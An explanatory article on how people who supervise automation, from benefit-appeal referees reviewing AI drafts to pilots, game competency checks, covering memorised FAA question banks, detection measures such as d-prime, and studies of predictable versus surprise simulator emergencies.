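# Gaming of competency checks for people who supervise AI and other automation

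## What competency checks for automation supervisors measure, and what gaming them means

A competency check is a test, simulation or work sample that decides whether a person may keep a role. Airline pilots, missile launch officers and airport security screeners take such checks periodically, and part of each job is watching automated equipment and stepping in when something goes wrong. Employers now give people similar responsibility for AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when necessary to reduce risk. The European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be competent. Here, an overseer is anyone whose job is to watch an automated system, notice its errors and step in. Gaming a check means raising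 one's result without raising the ability the check is meant to measure, whether or not that breaks a rule.

One such overseer is the referee who hears and decides appeals over unemployment benefits in Nevada. In March 2026, the state's employment agency was about to introduce a Google AI tool that reviews the evidence after a hearing, looks up the relevant law and drafts a ruling. The referee must sign off on the draft, and reviewing it can take 10 to 30 minutes. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the contract calls for nine in ten of the tool's decisions to be judged correct by state workers, though the agency wants a somewhat higher rate. In trials on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the documents, but the agency's director said these problems no longer occurred.

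Suppose the agency tested this referee once a year with twenty old appeals and their AI drafts, two of them wrong, the error rate the contract allows. The referee catches both. Someone who catches only half of all wrong drafts would do the same a quarter of the time, and someone who catches nine in ten would do it about four times in five, so a perfect result does little to distinguish them. A test with twenty wrong drafts would distinguish them far better (about ten caught against eighteen). But errors would then be much more common than in the referee's daily work, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, an effect researchers have studied closely in airport baggage screening. Neither test shows how carefully the referee reads in an ordinary week with no examiner present.

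### Why the checks recur

It is hard to judge an overseer from ordinary work. A wrong ruling signed by the referee looks like any other until somebody contests it. The agency can count the drafts the referee sends back, but a low count is equally consistent with a good AI tool and an inattentive referee.

The skill may also be fading. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge also worried that the first generation of monitors was relying on skills learned in manual work, which their successors would never acquire. A referee who wrote rulings for ten years before the software arrived has had practice that one who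 starts next year may never get. Better systems give operators less practice, so Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

Bainbridge also cited laboratory studies of vigilance, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. That figure does not carry over directly to people reading legal documents one at a time, but a milder form of the problem appears in their work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court papers against a list of legal requirements, some with AI recommendations and some without. When the AI recommendation was wrong, people who had seen it tended to reach the right answer slightly less often than people who had worked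 alone.

A simulation shows how much a reviewer's skill can matter. American states have begun using AI to look for errors in food-assistance (SNAP) cases, where the national payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, as Blake reported in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) models such a scheme and assumes that a human reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors the AI flags. When that figure was cut to 60%, reviewing only AI-flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the study's target. The result was also 17 when the AI's detection rate was cut from 80% to 60% and the reviewers' rate stayed at 80%. In this model the reviewer's ability matters about as much as the software's, but the 80% is an assumption, and a state would have to test its reviewers to find the real figure.

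### From a few tasks to a whole job

Validity is how far a result supports the conclusion drawn from it, here that the person can do the job. It is a property of the conclusion, not of the test. A multiple-choice test on unemployment law may support the conclusion that a referee knows the law but give hardly any support to the conclusion that the referee will notice a wrong statute in a fluent, well-organised draft.

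Every check involves a leap of this kind, because nobody can test the whole job. Koretz (2008), writing about school examinations, called test scores proxies for fuller measures that are almost always unavailable. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, divide the leap into four steps, following a framework by the measurement theorist Michael Kane. First, an examiner scores a performance and assumes that the score reflects what happened. Second, the examiner combines several scores and assumes that they represent everything the test could have covered. Third, the examiner assumes that doing well under test conditions means doing well in real life. Fourth, the examiner assumes that the result justifies a decision, such as renewing a licence. Any of these assumptions can fail without dishonesty. A scorer may misread an answer, a set of twenty appeals may include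 none about self-employment, and a referee may read more slowly when an examiner is in the room.

Simulation helps with part of this, since examiners can present conditions that a person would seldom meet in practice. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. A check can therefore contain only known kinds of error, and examiners can only hope that the same habits of checking will also catch unknown kinds.

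### Four routes around a check

The mildest way to game a check is to prepare only for what it tests. If the yearly test always includes a draft with a wrong statute and a draft that ignores a document, the referee can practice catching those two faults and neglect the rest. The score then accurately records how the referee did on the test, but it is a poor guide to how well they would catch other faults, because the examiner chose those two to stand for many others and the referee is now much better at them than at the others.

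Memorisation goes further, since the candidate no longer performs the task. Examiners usually draw each test from a bank of questions or scenarios, and candidates who have seen the bank can recall an answer instead of working it out. In an invented example, a bank holds 400 appeals, each test uses 40 of them, and the pass mark is 75%. A referee who judges 60% of unfamiliar appeals correctly should fail. If the same referee has memorised the answers to half the bank, the expected result is all 20 of the remembered appeals correct and 12 of the other 20. That makes 80%, which is a pass, and examiners cannot tell from the score which answers came from memory.

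People who never saw the question bank gain the same advantage when candidates who sit the check early tell later ones what came up. The early results may be sound, but the later ones are inflated by an amount that depends on who talked to whom. An examiner who ranks the two groups against each other is therefore partly ranking candidates by whom they know.

Delegation breaks the chain at its first step. Another person or an AI system does some or all of the check, so the score reflects the performance of whoever did the work. If the referee pastes the test appeals into a chatbot and copies its verdicts, the agency has measured the chatbot's performance, and the chatbot may make the same mistakes as the tool the referee supervises.

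### Study, gaming and cheating

Most preparation is legitimate, and some of it makes the result more accurate. A referee who loses marks because the test software is unfamiliar looks less able than they are, and an hour of practice with the software corrects this. Rereading the statute before the test raises both the score and the ability. Preparation counts as gaming if the gain in score would disappear on a new set of cases like those in the job.

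Gaming a check is different from cheating, which means breaking the check's rules. Cheating usually involves gaming, but much gaming is allowed. For example, when an examining body publishes its question bank, candidates may memorize the answers. Someone can also cheat without gaming, as when a candidate looks at a case beforehand, against the rules, and then studies the law behind it until they understand it.

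Gaming can be hard to separate from real improvement. Suppose a colleague mentions to the referee that this year's test is "heavy on repealed statutes". The referee spends the weekend learning to check every citation against the current code, passes, and keeps doing it at work. The public benefits, because wrong citations are a real fault in AI-drafted rulings. But the score now overstates how well the referee would catch other kinds of errors, because of a tip that other candidates may not have had. The gain is part ability and part gaming, and to measure how much of each, the agency would have to give the referee a second test with different faults and no tip.

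### Errors caught and false alarms

For a job that consists of finding errors, the obvious score is the detection rate, which is the share of real or planted errors that a reviewer catches. (A planted error is a known fault that someone puts into the material on purpose.) This score is very easy to game on its own, because a reviewer who rejects every draft catches every wrong one. Checks therefore also need to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags, which is also 100% for a reviewer who rejects everything.

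The two rates rise and fall together as a reviewer becomes more or less suspicious, and psychologists have a standard way of separating suspicion from skill. Each item gives the reviewer some impression of how likely it is to be faulty. Faulty items give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever passes a certain threshold. A jumpy reviewer sets the threshold low. A skilled one sees the two groups as further apart. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is that distance, and Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give it as:

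d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z of a percentage is the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that percentage of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z of 50% is 0, z of 90% is about 1.28 and z of 10% is about −1.28.

Two reviewers can both catch 90% of errors and still have very different d′ scores. If one wrongly flags 10% of sound drafts, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. If the other wrongly flags 60%, for which z is about 0.25, d′ is about 1.03. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, both reviewers catch 90 of those, but the first also sends back 90 sound drafts and the second 540. A reviewer who flags 99% of both sound and wrong drafts has a d′ of zero.

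The measure has a known weakness. It assumes that impressions of faulty items and of sound items are equally spread out, and real faults vary a good deal in how hard they are to see. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 certified airport screeners judge simulated X-ray images of bags, under normal instructions and under instructions to flag more readily. Their d′ fell under the second set, though nothing had happened to their skill. An alternative measure, d<sub>a</sub>, allows for unequal spread:

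d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(detection rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

The number s is the spread for sound items divided by the spread for faulty ones. Sterchi and colleagues estimated s at 0.5 from a second experiment with 124 screeners, and they recommend reporting d<sub>a</sub> with that value alongside d′. For the two reviewers above, d<sub>a</sub> is about 2.43 and 1.46. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks by more than a third, which would matter to anyone setting a pass mark between them.

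### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Writers on testing often explain gaming by Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as Davies notes in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*. Goodhart's own claim was narrower. He said that a regularity found in past statistics is likely to fail "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). He had in mind a fairly stable relation between the money supply and the state of the British economy, which broke down once policymakers tried to use it to guide policy. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that such regularities can be genuine and still depend on the institutions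 in force when the data were collected. A competency check rests on a similar regularity. Perhaps referees who did well on a trial version of the test also caught more errors at work, at a time when nobody's job depended on the result and nobody had a reason to learn the questions.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is more directly about how people behave. The more people rely on a number for social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to track. For competency checks, that pressure depends mainly on the stakes, meaning what a person gains or loses by the result.

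Neither law predicts that every target fails, or how fast, or by how much. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, gives two counterexamples to the popular version. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the number of smallpox infections remained a good measure of progress for people trying to eliminate the disease. In both, the target is the outcome people want. Davies concludes that "teaching to the test" is a misnomer for failing to test the outcome one wants. This is sound advice for examiners up to a point, and an unannounced check on real work, whose time or content the overseer does not know beforehand, follows it more closely than a yearly exam. But no examiner can test the outcome that matters in the referee's case, which is what happens when the AI tool makes an uncommon mistake that nobody has foreseen.

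## Pilot knowledge tests drawn from a published question bank

Memorisation is easiest to study when the question bank is public. From the mid-1980s until about 2004, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots in the United States, published the questions that could appear in its written tests. In the early 2000s, the private pilot test had 60 multiple-choice questions, each with three possible answers, on subjects such as weather, regulations and flight planning. The questions came from a bank of 915, and the pass mark was 70%. Candidates who passed still had to satisfy an examiner in an oral test and a flight test before they could get a certificate.

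*FAA Pilot Knowledge Tests* (Casner, Jones and colleagues, 2004), a study for NASA, described how little a candidate needed to learn. Candidates could use flash cards with the FAA's question number on one side and the letter of the right answer on the other, without reading the questions. One flight-planning question involved an airport called Addison, and the answer was traditionally A. In another, a flight to an airport called Redbird took 8 minutes, which candidates could remember by picturing a red bird flying in a figure of eight. Such tricks saved the most time on questions that otherwise required a long calculation.

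### Tests finished in two minutes

Candidates took the tests on computers that recorded their times. In the FAA's figures for 2002, the private pilot test took 73 minutes on average, but the fastest candidate finished in 2 minutes, or about 2 seconds a question. The fastest time was also 2 minutes for the instrument rating, which pilots need for flying in cloud, and 11 minutes for the commercial certificate. One question asked how long a pilot could circle over Durango, Colorado, before leaving for another airport, given the fuel on board, the rate of consumption and the wind. Candidates took 569 seconds on average, and the fastest took 6. A question about the time, heading, distance and fuel for a descent took 195 seconds on average and 5 at the fastest.

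A candidate cannot work out a fuel reserve in six seconds, but could guess in that time and would be right one time in three. The FAA's figures do not pair times with scores or include the number of candidates who were this fast. Better evidence comes from a December 2003 meeting between the FAA, flight-training companies and universities. According to AVweb's *The Pilot's Lounge #70*, some candidates were finishing the test in under ten minutes with excellent marks, which guessing cannot explain.

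Casner and colleagues raised the possibility that a candidate might learn the subject properly and then memorise the bank as well, to get the test over with. The fast times would then be evidence of memorisation but not of ignorance, and the candidate would deserve the certificate.

### The NASA experiment

Casner and colleagues tested what candidates actually knew by recruiting 48 student pilots from flight schools in the San Francisco Bay Area who had just taken the real private pilot test. Most took the experimental test immediately afterwards and the rest within three days, so they had little time to forget. They answered anonymously and without a time limit.

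The researchers divided the FAA's questions into skills questions, which require a procedure such as reading a coded weather report or calculating fuel, and knowledge questions, which require a fact or some reasoning about a concept. They altered some questions and left others unchanged. Half the students took a 50-question test with the first five question types in the table below. The other half took a 20-question test that compared unaltered knowledge questions with new ones.

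| Question type | What the researchers changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, unaltered | Nothing | 87.9% |
| Skills, different data | The weather report, chart or figures | 73.8% |
| Knowledge, unaltered | Nothing | 87.5% (20-question paper) |
| Knowledge, shuffled | The order of the answers | No different from unaltered |
| Knowledge, reworded | Sentence structure and non-technical words | No different from unaltered |
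| Knowledge, different | A new question on the same concept | 64.6% (20-question paper) |

Both falls were statistically significant, and the score on new knowledge questions was below the pass mark. Guessing makes the falls look smaller than they are, because someone who knows nothing still scores about 33% on three-option questions. If students guessed blindly whenever they didn't know an answer, a score of 87.5% means they knew about 81% of the answers, and a score of 64.6% means they knew about 47%.

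Casner and colleagues were encouraged by the results for shuffled and reworded questions. Their worst fear had been that students were memorising the answer letter for each question number or recognising the look of a sentence, and the students in this sample evidently were not. They could find the right answer when it was moved or slightly reworded, but many lacked the knowledge surrounding it. For instance, two FAA questions about wing flaps had essentially the same answer, that flaps allow a steeper approach without a higher speed. The correct answer to the researchers' new question was that flaps allow safe flight at slower speeds during approach and landing, so a student who had learned only the bank's one fact about flaps would have to guess. Similarly, a student could know the wind in the bank's weather report without being able to read another report. Scores on the bank's questions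 therefore no longer fairly represented what students knew about flying.

The experiment's main weakness, which Casner and colleagues acknowledged, is that the new knowledge questions may have been harder than the existing ones. Three flight instructors wrote them and had to agree that each tested the same concept as an existing question and was no more difficult. But the new question about flaps may still have been harder, because all three options concern airspeed and are plausible. One of the FAA's own questions included the weak option that flaps save the pilot from keeping pressure on the controls. The researchers did not give both sets to people who had seen neither, which would have shown whether the new questions were harder.

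The researchers also suspected that some students made little effort on unfamiliar questions. The students had just sat a long exam, and they received either the price of the real test or a NASA T-shirt regardless of their score. The researchers argued that even if a student's score fell through lack of effort, the fall implies that the student had answered the familiar questions from memory rather than by working them out. That is reasonable for calculations, but less so for a question about flaps.

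The result for skills questions is more reliable, though the fall was smaller (14 points against 23). The new question had the same form as the old one and only the data differed, so a large difference in difficulty is unlikely.

### Passing without any knowledge of aviation

Europe kept its questions secret, but in 2009 the European Aviation Safety Agency was considering publishing them because its rulemaking procedures called for open consultation. It commissioned a study, *Impact assessment of the publication of questions of theoretical examinations* (Moebus, Moebus and colleagues, 2009), to find out whether students could pass by rote. Twenty University of Zurich students who knew nothing about aviation spent a day on 136 meteorology questions from a flight school's preparation course for airline pilots, reading each question with its answer at least five times. The next day they took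 a test containing those 136 questions and 136 reworded versions. A week later they learned another 136 questions and took a 544-question test covering both sets.

The average score was above the European pass mark of 75% in every condition, and fifteen of the twenty students passed overall. Rewording the questions and shuffling the answers lowered their scores by only 3.7 points in the first test and by 2.5 points on the newly learned questions in the second. After a week without further study, their scores on the first set had fallen by less than 4 points.

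The Zurich students had only rote learning to rely on, and they still coped well with rewording. The fact that the American student pilots did equally well on reworded questions is therefore only weak evidence that they understood the subject. To detect memorisation, examiners have to change the data or ask about something else.

A larger question bank should be harder to memorise, and the researchers tried to estimate how much harder. Their table projects a score of 68.2% for a bank of 1,000 questions and 34.6% for one of 10,000, roughly the size of the European bank. Guessing alone would give 25%. The researchers got these projections by extending a curve from three data points, all at 272 questions or fewer, and they acknowledged that other curves would fit as well. Their printed formula for the curve gives about 71% at 10,000 questions, twice the figure in their table. The projections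 are therefore too unreliable to use for choosing the size of a question bank.

Candidates could spread the thirteen subjects over several sittings, so they did not need to learn the whole bank at once. Moebus and colleagues calculated that someone who memorised two subjects every three weeks might finish in five months. They recommended that, before any publication, the bank should be at least doubled in size and candidates should have a limited time to complete all the subjects.

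They also argued that the American students would probably have passed even without access to the questions, since the students scored 73.8% on skills questions with new data. This is doubtful, because the real test contained only a few skills questions. At the scores Casner and colleagues found, the average student would reach 70% on a test of entirely unseen questions only if nearly 60% of them were skills questions. But students with no bank to memorise would have studied differently, and neither study can show how well they would then have done.

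### What pilots remember afterwards

A private pilot passes the written test once, and the recurring check after that is a flight review every 24 months. Airline pilots also take regular simulator checks, but they can often predict the emergencies. In *Retention of Aeronautical Knowledge*, Casner, Heraldez and Jones (2007) gave 60 certificated pilots ten questions from the FAA's private pilot bank, excluding questions with long calculations. The average score was 74.8%, and 23% of the pilots scored below the 70% pass mark. The national average on the real test was 85%, though the researchers warned against a formal comparison because they had used so few questions.

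Total flying time had almost no relation to the score. Among pilots who were neither teaching nor working towards another certificate, those with a more recent flight review did better. Among those preparing for a practical test, scores rose as the test approached. This suggests that pilots revise for checks and then forget the material, though some may never have known much of it. The 60 pilots had presumably prepared with the published bank, and the study had no record of how well each had understood the subject at the time, so it cannot show whether they had forgotten material they once understood or only answers they had memorised.

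A second experiment tested whether 24 pilots could work out if an aircraft's load was too heavy or badly distributed, which private pilots have to do before flying. When the aircraft was one they flew regularly, 83% recognised an unsafe load, but only half did with the charts for an aircraft they had never flown. These working pilots had no exam to game, yet their skill still depended on familiar materials. Unfamiliar materials may also have caused some of the fall in the 2004 experiment, when students met new charts and figures.

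In a third experiment, 18 pilots answered questions on regulations and indicated whether they were certain. For one rule about carrying passengers at night, 44% gave the correct answer and 72% were certain they had. Most of the wrong answers were simplified rules that would have kept the pilot within the law, but the pilots did not know they were simplifications. People who do not notice that they have forgotten a rule have no reason to look it up, which is an argument for repeating the test.

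### Secret questions and the failures of 2011

In July 2003, after seeing the work by Casner and colleagues among other evidence, the FAA made three changes. It removed the question numbers from the published bank, shuffled the answers in each test and published only a few examples of each type of skills question, so that candidates would face the same kind of problem with different data. Skills questions took much longer than other questions but counted for no more, so a candidate could still avoid working them out by guessing at all of them, and lose only a few marks.

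AVweb reported that average scores dropped as soon as the FAA shuffled the answers, and that candidates complained that the answers were not in the correct order. Shuffling made no difference in the NASA experiment, but that experiment shuffled only knowledge questions, and memorised answer letters are most useful for calculations. Its sample of about two dozen volunteers could also easily have missed a habit that only a minority of candidates had.

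At the December 2003 meeting, the FAA proposed to withhold more questions, and some teachers objected that the published bank contained mistakes. One question asked whom to tell about a suspected radioactive leak, and the answer scored as correct was an agency abolished in 1977. Instructors could warn students about such questions while the FAA published them, but if they were secret, a candidate who knew the subject would lose the mark.

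By about 2004 the FAA had stopped publishing live test questions, but companies kept selling study guides with close copies. In February 2011 the FAA introduced many new questions without notice. Failures rose sharply, especially in Fundamentals of Instructing, a test for future flight instructors on how to teach. *President's Perspective*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reported that the pass rate fell from 86% to 43%. The 86% is uncertain, because FAA figures reproduced in *New Pilot Tests Miss Fundamental Marks*, on the aviation blog Jetwhine, show about 98% passing each year from 2002 to 2009. Jetwhine also reported that failures in several university programmes rose from 13% in January to 58% in February, so AOPA's 86% may describe those programmes rather than the country.

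Goyer (2011) argued in *Going Direct* that memorisation did not explain all the new failures, because many of the new questions were hard even for people who knew the subject. AOPA's *Industry, FAA seek fix for knowledge tests* cited university students who had scored in the upper 90s on practice exams after a semester of study and then failed. This example is ambiguous, since practice exams resembling the old bank would also reward memorisation.

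The FAA's corrections provide a rough test of the objection. In May 2011 it withdrew six questions from the instructing test and regraded the candidates who had missed them, which turned about 200 failures into passes. About 5,100 people took this test in 2009. If numbers were similar in 2011, about 1,300 people took it between February and early May, and a 50% pass rate would mean about 650 failures. Reversing 200 of those, or about three in ten, would raise the pass rate to about 65%, still well below both earlier figures.

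Bad questions were therefore a substantial part of the problem but probably not most of it. The FAA also agreed to review 12 more questions that outside experts found ambiguous. Besides bad questions and memorisation, a third cause was a change in the source material. AOPA's *FAA to modify FOI exam changes, re-grade tests* explained that the new questions all came from the 2008 edition of the FAA's instructor handbook, whereas the old ones had come from the previous edition. Some candidates had studied the wrong edition in good faith. Without a statistical comparison of old and new questions, nobody can say how many failures each cause produced.

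A later study, *Airmen Written Testing* (Counts, 2013), surveyed and tested 41 student pilots at Middle Tennessee State University. Of these, 88% agreed that they had tried to memorise questions and answers from commercial guides. The students scored lower on a short test of unpublished questions than on their official FAA test, but the difference was statistically significant only when Counts included the most ambiguous question. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how much memorising inflated results, though the survey is good evidence that the practice continued after the FAA stopped publishing the question bank.

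### How the FAA protects its questions now

An advisory committee recommended that the FAA resume publishing its question bank by the end of 2012, with the numbers removed from calculation questions. Counts was suspicious of the companies that sold test preparation and had a voice in FAA testing policy. The FAA now releases sample tests but no live questions, and it revises questions continually, partly for security (*Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025).

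The FAA now works with a testing company, PSI, to find bad questions. According to the FAA's *Airman Testing Community Advisory* (2026), specialists review any question whose statistics fall short of set benchmarks, and candidates can comment on questions during the test. Some tests also include unscored trial questions, so the FAA can see how they perform before counting them. Trial questions are a sensible precaution, but the FAA was already putting two or three in each test in 2003, and it still had the failures of 2011.

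Even when questions are kept secret, candidates can remember them and pass them on. In the late 1960s, before the FAA published its bank, one training company paid candidates cash for each question they could repeat word for word. *FAA Knowledge Tests Are Changing*, by GroundSchool, a company that sells pilot courses, suggests that some competitors may still offer incentives for this. It also reports that since 2023 the FAA and PSI have replaced groups of questions about every three months, so a leaked question is useful for less time.

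Charts were even easier to prepare for, because the FAA published them in a booklet. GroundSchool's *Demise of the Knowledge Test Supplement* (2026) points out that until 2026, candidates for the instrument rating could study the same approach chart for an airport in Maine that the FAA had printed in 2017. The FAA has been moving images into the test questions, where nobody can preview them. It set October 26, 2026 as the date for adding images from outside the booklet to the instrument and small-drone tests.

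PSI also plans to use computers to generate questions from templates, with different values each time. This would catch candidates who know the answer for only one set of figures, and it would be much cheaper than writing each question by hand. It would do less about the larger drop in scores that Casner and colleagues found on new questions about the same concept, because a template changes only the numbers in a problem.

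None of this has made the private pilot test noticeably harder to pass. The pass rate was 90.0% in the FAA's *2016 Airman Knowledge Tests* and 89.6% in its *2025 Airman Knowledge Tests*. The pass rate for the instructing test had recovered to 94.4% by 2016 and reached 99.1% in 2025. Pass rates can't show whether candidates learned the new handbook or the study guides caught up with the new questions. Comparing pilots' scores with their accident records would test more directly whether the scores mean anything, but when AVweb's writer asked in 2003 whether the FAA had done this, the writer was told that nobody had tried.

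## Airline simulator checks whose emergencies pilots can predict

Airline pilots typically take a simulator check every six to twelve months. They have to fly, so they can't pass by memorising answers. Two pilots sit in a replica of their cockpit, on a platform that tilts and shakes, while an examiner behind them triggers failures from a control panel. The crew might have an engine fail on take-off, climb on the other one, fly an approach through cloud and abandon the landing at the last moment. The examiner grades each manoeuvre. Pilots who fail get more training and another check, and repeated failures can end a career.

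Pilots can easily predict the emergencies in simulator checks, even without leaks, because aviation rules require standardised scenarios and airlines may rehearse these with pilots in the same form beforehand. Flying's *Are Airlines Training Pilots for the Real World?* also describes airlines' long-standing habit of presenting one emergency at a time, so a pilot who has just lost an engine can be fairly sure that nothing else will fail.

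Rehearsing for a known test is the mildest way to game a check, and here the employer arranges the rehearsal. It teaches a real skill, since flying away from a runway on one engine takes practice. But in a real emergency, a pilot has to notice a problem and identify it before carrying out the right procedure. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail can skip the first two steps, which are much of an overseer's job. Annemarie Landman, who studies pilot training in the Netherlands, told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned only in scripted scenarios may be "brittle", meaning that they may fail in an emergency.

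### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar form

In 2013, Steve Casner, the NASA psychologist who worked on the study of the FAA's question bank, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how 18 working Boeing 747 pilots handled emergencies in a realistic simulator. When the emergencies matched those in training, all 18 pilots responded correctly, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2015). The pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in forms they had not met before.

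The same pilots flew both versions, so differences in skill between pilots can't explain the result. All 18 were perfect in the practised version, so an examiner could not have used it to tell which of them would struggle later. Geven concluded that pilots have to learn to recognise an emergency in its various forms, and that the usual drills skip this step.

The pilots also took longer to respond to unexpected events. But the researchers did not report checking how surprised the pilots were, as *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) pointed out. The errors could therefore have come from surprise, the unfamiliar form of the emergencies, or both.

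### A stall the pilots did not expect

Two other experiments focused on a single emergency, the aerodynamic stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, even close to the ground, where they badly want to raise it. A device called a stick shaker warns them of a stall by vibrating the control column. In February 2009, the captain of a Colgan Air flight responded wrongly to this warning on the approach to Buffalo, New York. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground, as *A sociotechnical systems analysis of aircraft aerodynamic stall events* recounts.

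*An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2014) reports an FAA experiment that gave 45 airline pilots a surprise stall in a Boeing 737 simulator. The researchers first briefed the pilots on a new recovery procedure, whose key step is to hold the nose down until the stick shaker stops. They then asked each pilot to fly an approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington, supposedly to get used to the simulator. At 2,100 feet, a 74-knot tailwind built up over five seconds and the aircraft stalled.

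All 45 pilots recovered, but only 10 followed the whole procedure, and only 19 held the nose down until the warning stopped. One pilot kept saying "get the nose down" without doing it, and afterwards could not explain why. That pilot's aircraft started about 1,950 feet above the ground, banked to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet.

The pilots then practised announced stalls until they were proficient, and took an announced check. Their average rating was better than 2 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 6 (loss of control). The contrast with the surprise stall exaggerates the effect of surprise, because the pilots practised between the two. Many pilots also flew their first announced stall badly. Some may have reverted to an older procedure, in which pilots added thrust and tried to lose as little height as possible.

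Landman and colleagues made a fairer comparison. Twenty airline pilots practised eight recoveries in a research simulator and then faced the same stall twice, once announced and once as a surprise. They knew the announced stall would come as they passed a landmark. Before the surprise stall, the researchers convinced them that the stall exercises were over and that a new part of the session, on spatial disorientation, had begun. The stall then came while the pilots were looking away from their instruments to rate how sick they felt. The order of the two stalls varied between pilots.

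The researchers scored four actions based on the FAA procedure, such as pushing the nose down to start the recovery. Six of the 20 pilots did equally well in the announced and surprise stalls, and the other 14 missed one to three more actions when surprised. As a group, the pilots missed 27 more actions in the surprise stall, out of a possible 80.

This is good evidence that testing pilots with announced emergencies overestimates how well they would handle unannounced ones. Some of the difference may come from distraction, though several pilots said these distractions were realistic. The researchers lacked the means and qualifications to train the pilots to full proficiency, and they could not rule out that full proficiency protects against surprise. Every pilot recovered without a dramatic loss of height, so the missed actions did not lead to a simulated crash.

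### Varied practice and a surprise test

In 2018 Landman's group tested whether varied practice would make the skills of 20 other airline pilots less brittle. The researchers varied the training but gave every pilot the same final test, so the experiment did not try out a new kind of check.

The simulator looked like an airliner but flew like a small twin-propeller aircraft, which was largely unfamiliar to the pilots. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs, about half an hour in all. Six were take-offs with an engine failure, four were low passes over the runway with an engine failure, and four were low passes with a rudder failure.

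Ten pilots, the predictable group, knew before practising what would fail and how to respond, and they finished one type of run before starting the next. The other ten, the varied group, knew only that something would fail, and the researchers explained the failure after the first run of each pair. The researchers also mixed the types of run for this group and varied the timing, the wind and which side failed. The varied group therefore met 14 different situations, compared with four for the predictable group.

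The surprise test took place at a different simulated airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both problems separately but had never had to land with them. Below about 80 knots, the controls could not hold the aircraft level against the uneven thrust. A pilot could solve this by landing fast, or by descending steeply with little power. Three pilots in the predictable group added power, which made the problem worse.

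| Result in the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final stage in which pilots used uneven throttle to steady the aircraft | 46% | 18% |

If the type of practice made no difference, a gap in runway landings at least this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in 180.

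Landman and colleagues also ran two control tests. In one, the airspeed indicator began to read too low, a surprise unrelated to the practice. The two groups of pilots performed about equally well, so the varied group does not seem to have been better at handling surprises in general. In the other, the pilots made an announced landing with a fixed rudder, once before the practice and once after. The groups again did not differ significantly, which suggests that the varied group was not simply better at flying by hand. But with only ten pilots in each group, both tests could have missed a moderate difference.

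The small groups also make the size of the benefit uncertain. The researchers did not train anyone to full proficiency, and they gave the surprise test soon after the practice, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last until a check six months later. They changed several things at once, so the varied group may have gained from not knowing what would fail, from seeing more situations, or from the mixed order.

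An examiner watching the practice runs might well have wrongly preferred the predictable group, which named the failures faster, as expected of people who knew what was coming.

### First looks

American airlines have been able to join the Advanced Qualification Program, a voluntary alternative to the FAA's standard training rules, since 1990. An airline in the programme analyses the pilot's job task by task and designs its own training and checks from that analysis. In its *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), the FAA argues that checking one manoeuvre at a time breaks a flight into artificial pieces, whereas most accidents come from a chain of errors. Airlines in the programme therefore also grade crews on whole simulated flights.

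The programme directly counters last-minute rehearsal with a check called a first look. In a recurrent session, pilots fly selected manoeuvres before any briefing, training or practice on them, and an instructor grades the result. The pilots then train and fly graded manoeuvres again. The FAA uses one rating scale for first looks, for manoeuvres after training and for whole simulated flights, so an airline can compare the grades.

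Suppose 80% of pilots fly a single-engine approach to the required standard at first look, and 97% do so after practice. A check held after practice would record only the 97%, but the 80% better indicates how the same pilots would have flown the approach a week earlier. An airline can pool first-look grades over several years to see which skills fade between sessions and whether the sessions are too far apart.

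Pilots can still prepare for a first look, because they know when the session is and can guess some of the manoeuvres. They may revise at home, as private pilots seem to do before their own tests, though they have less reason to if a poor first look leads only to extra practice. An airline can learn from a first look how well a pilot has retained a skill. But because the manoeuvres are standard, it learns little about whether the pilot would recognise the same emergency in another form.

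### Evidence-based training

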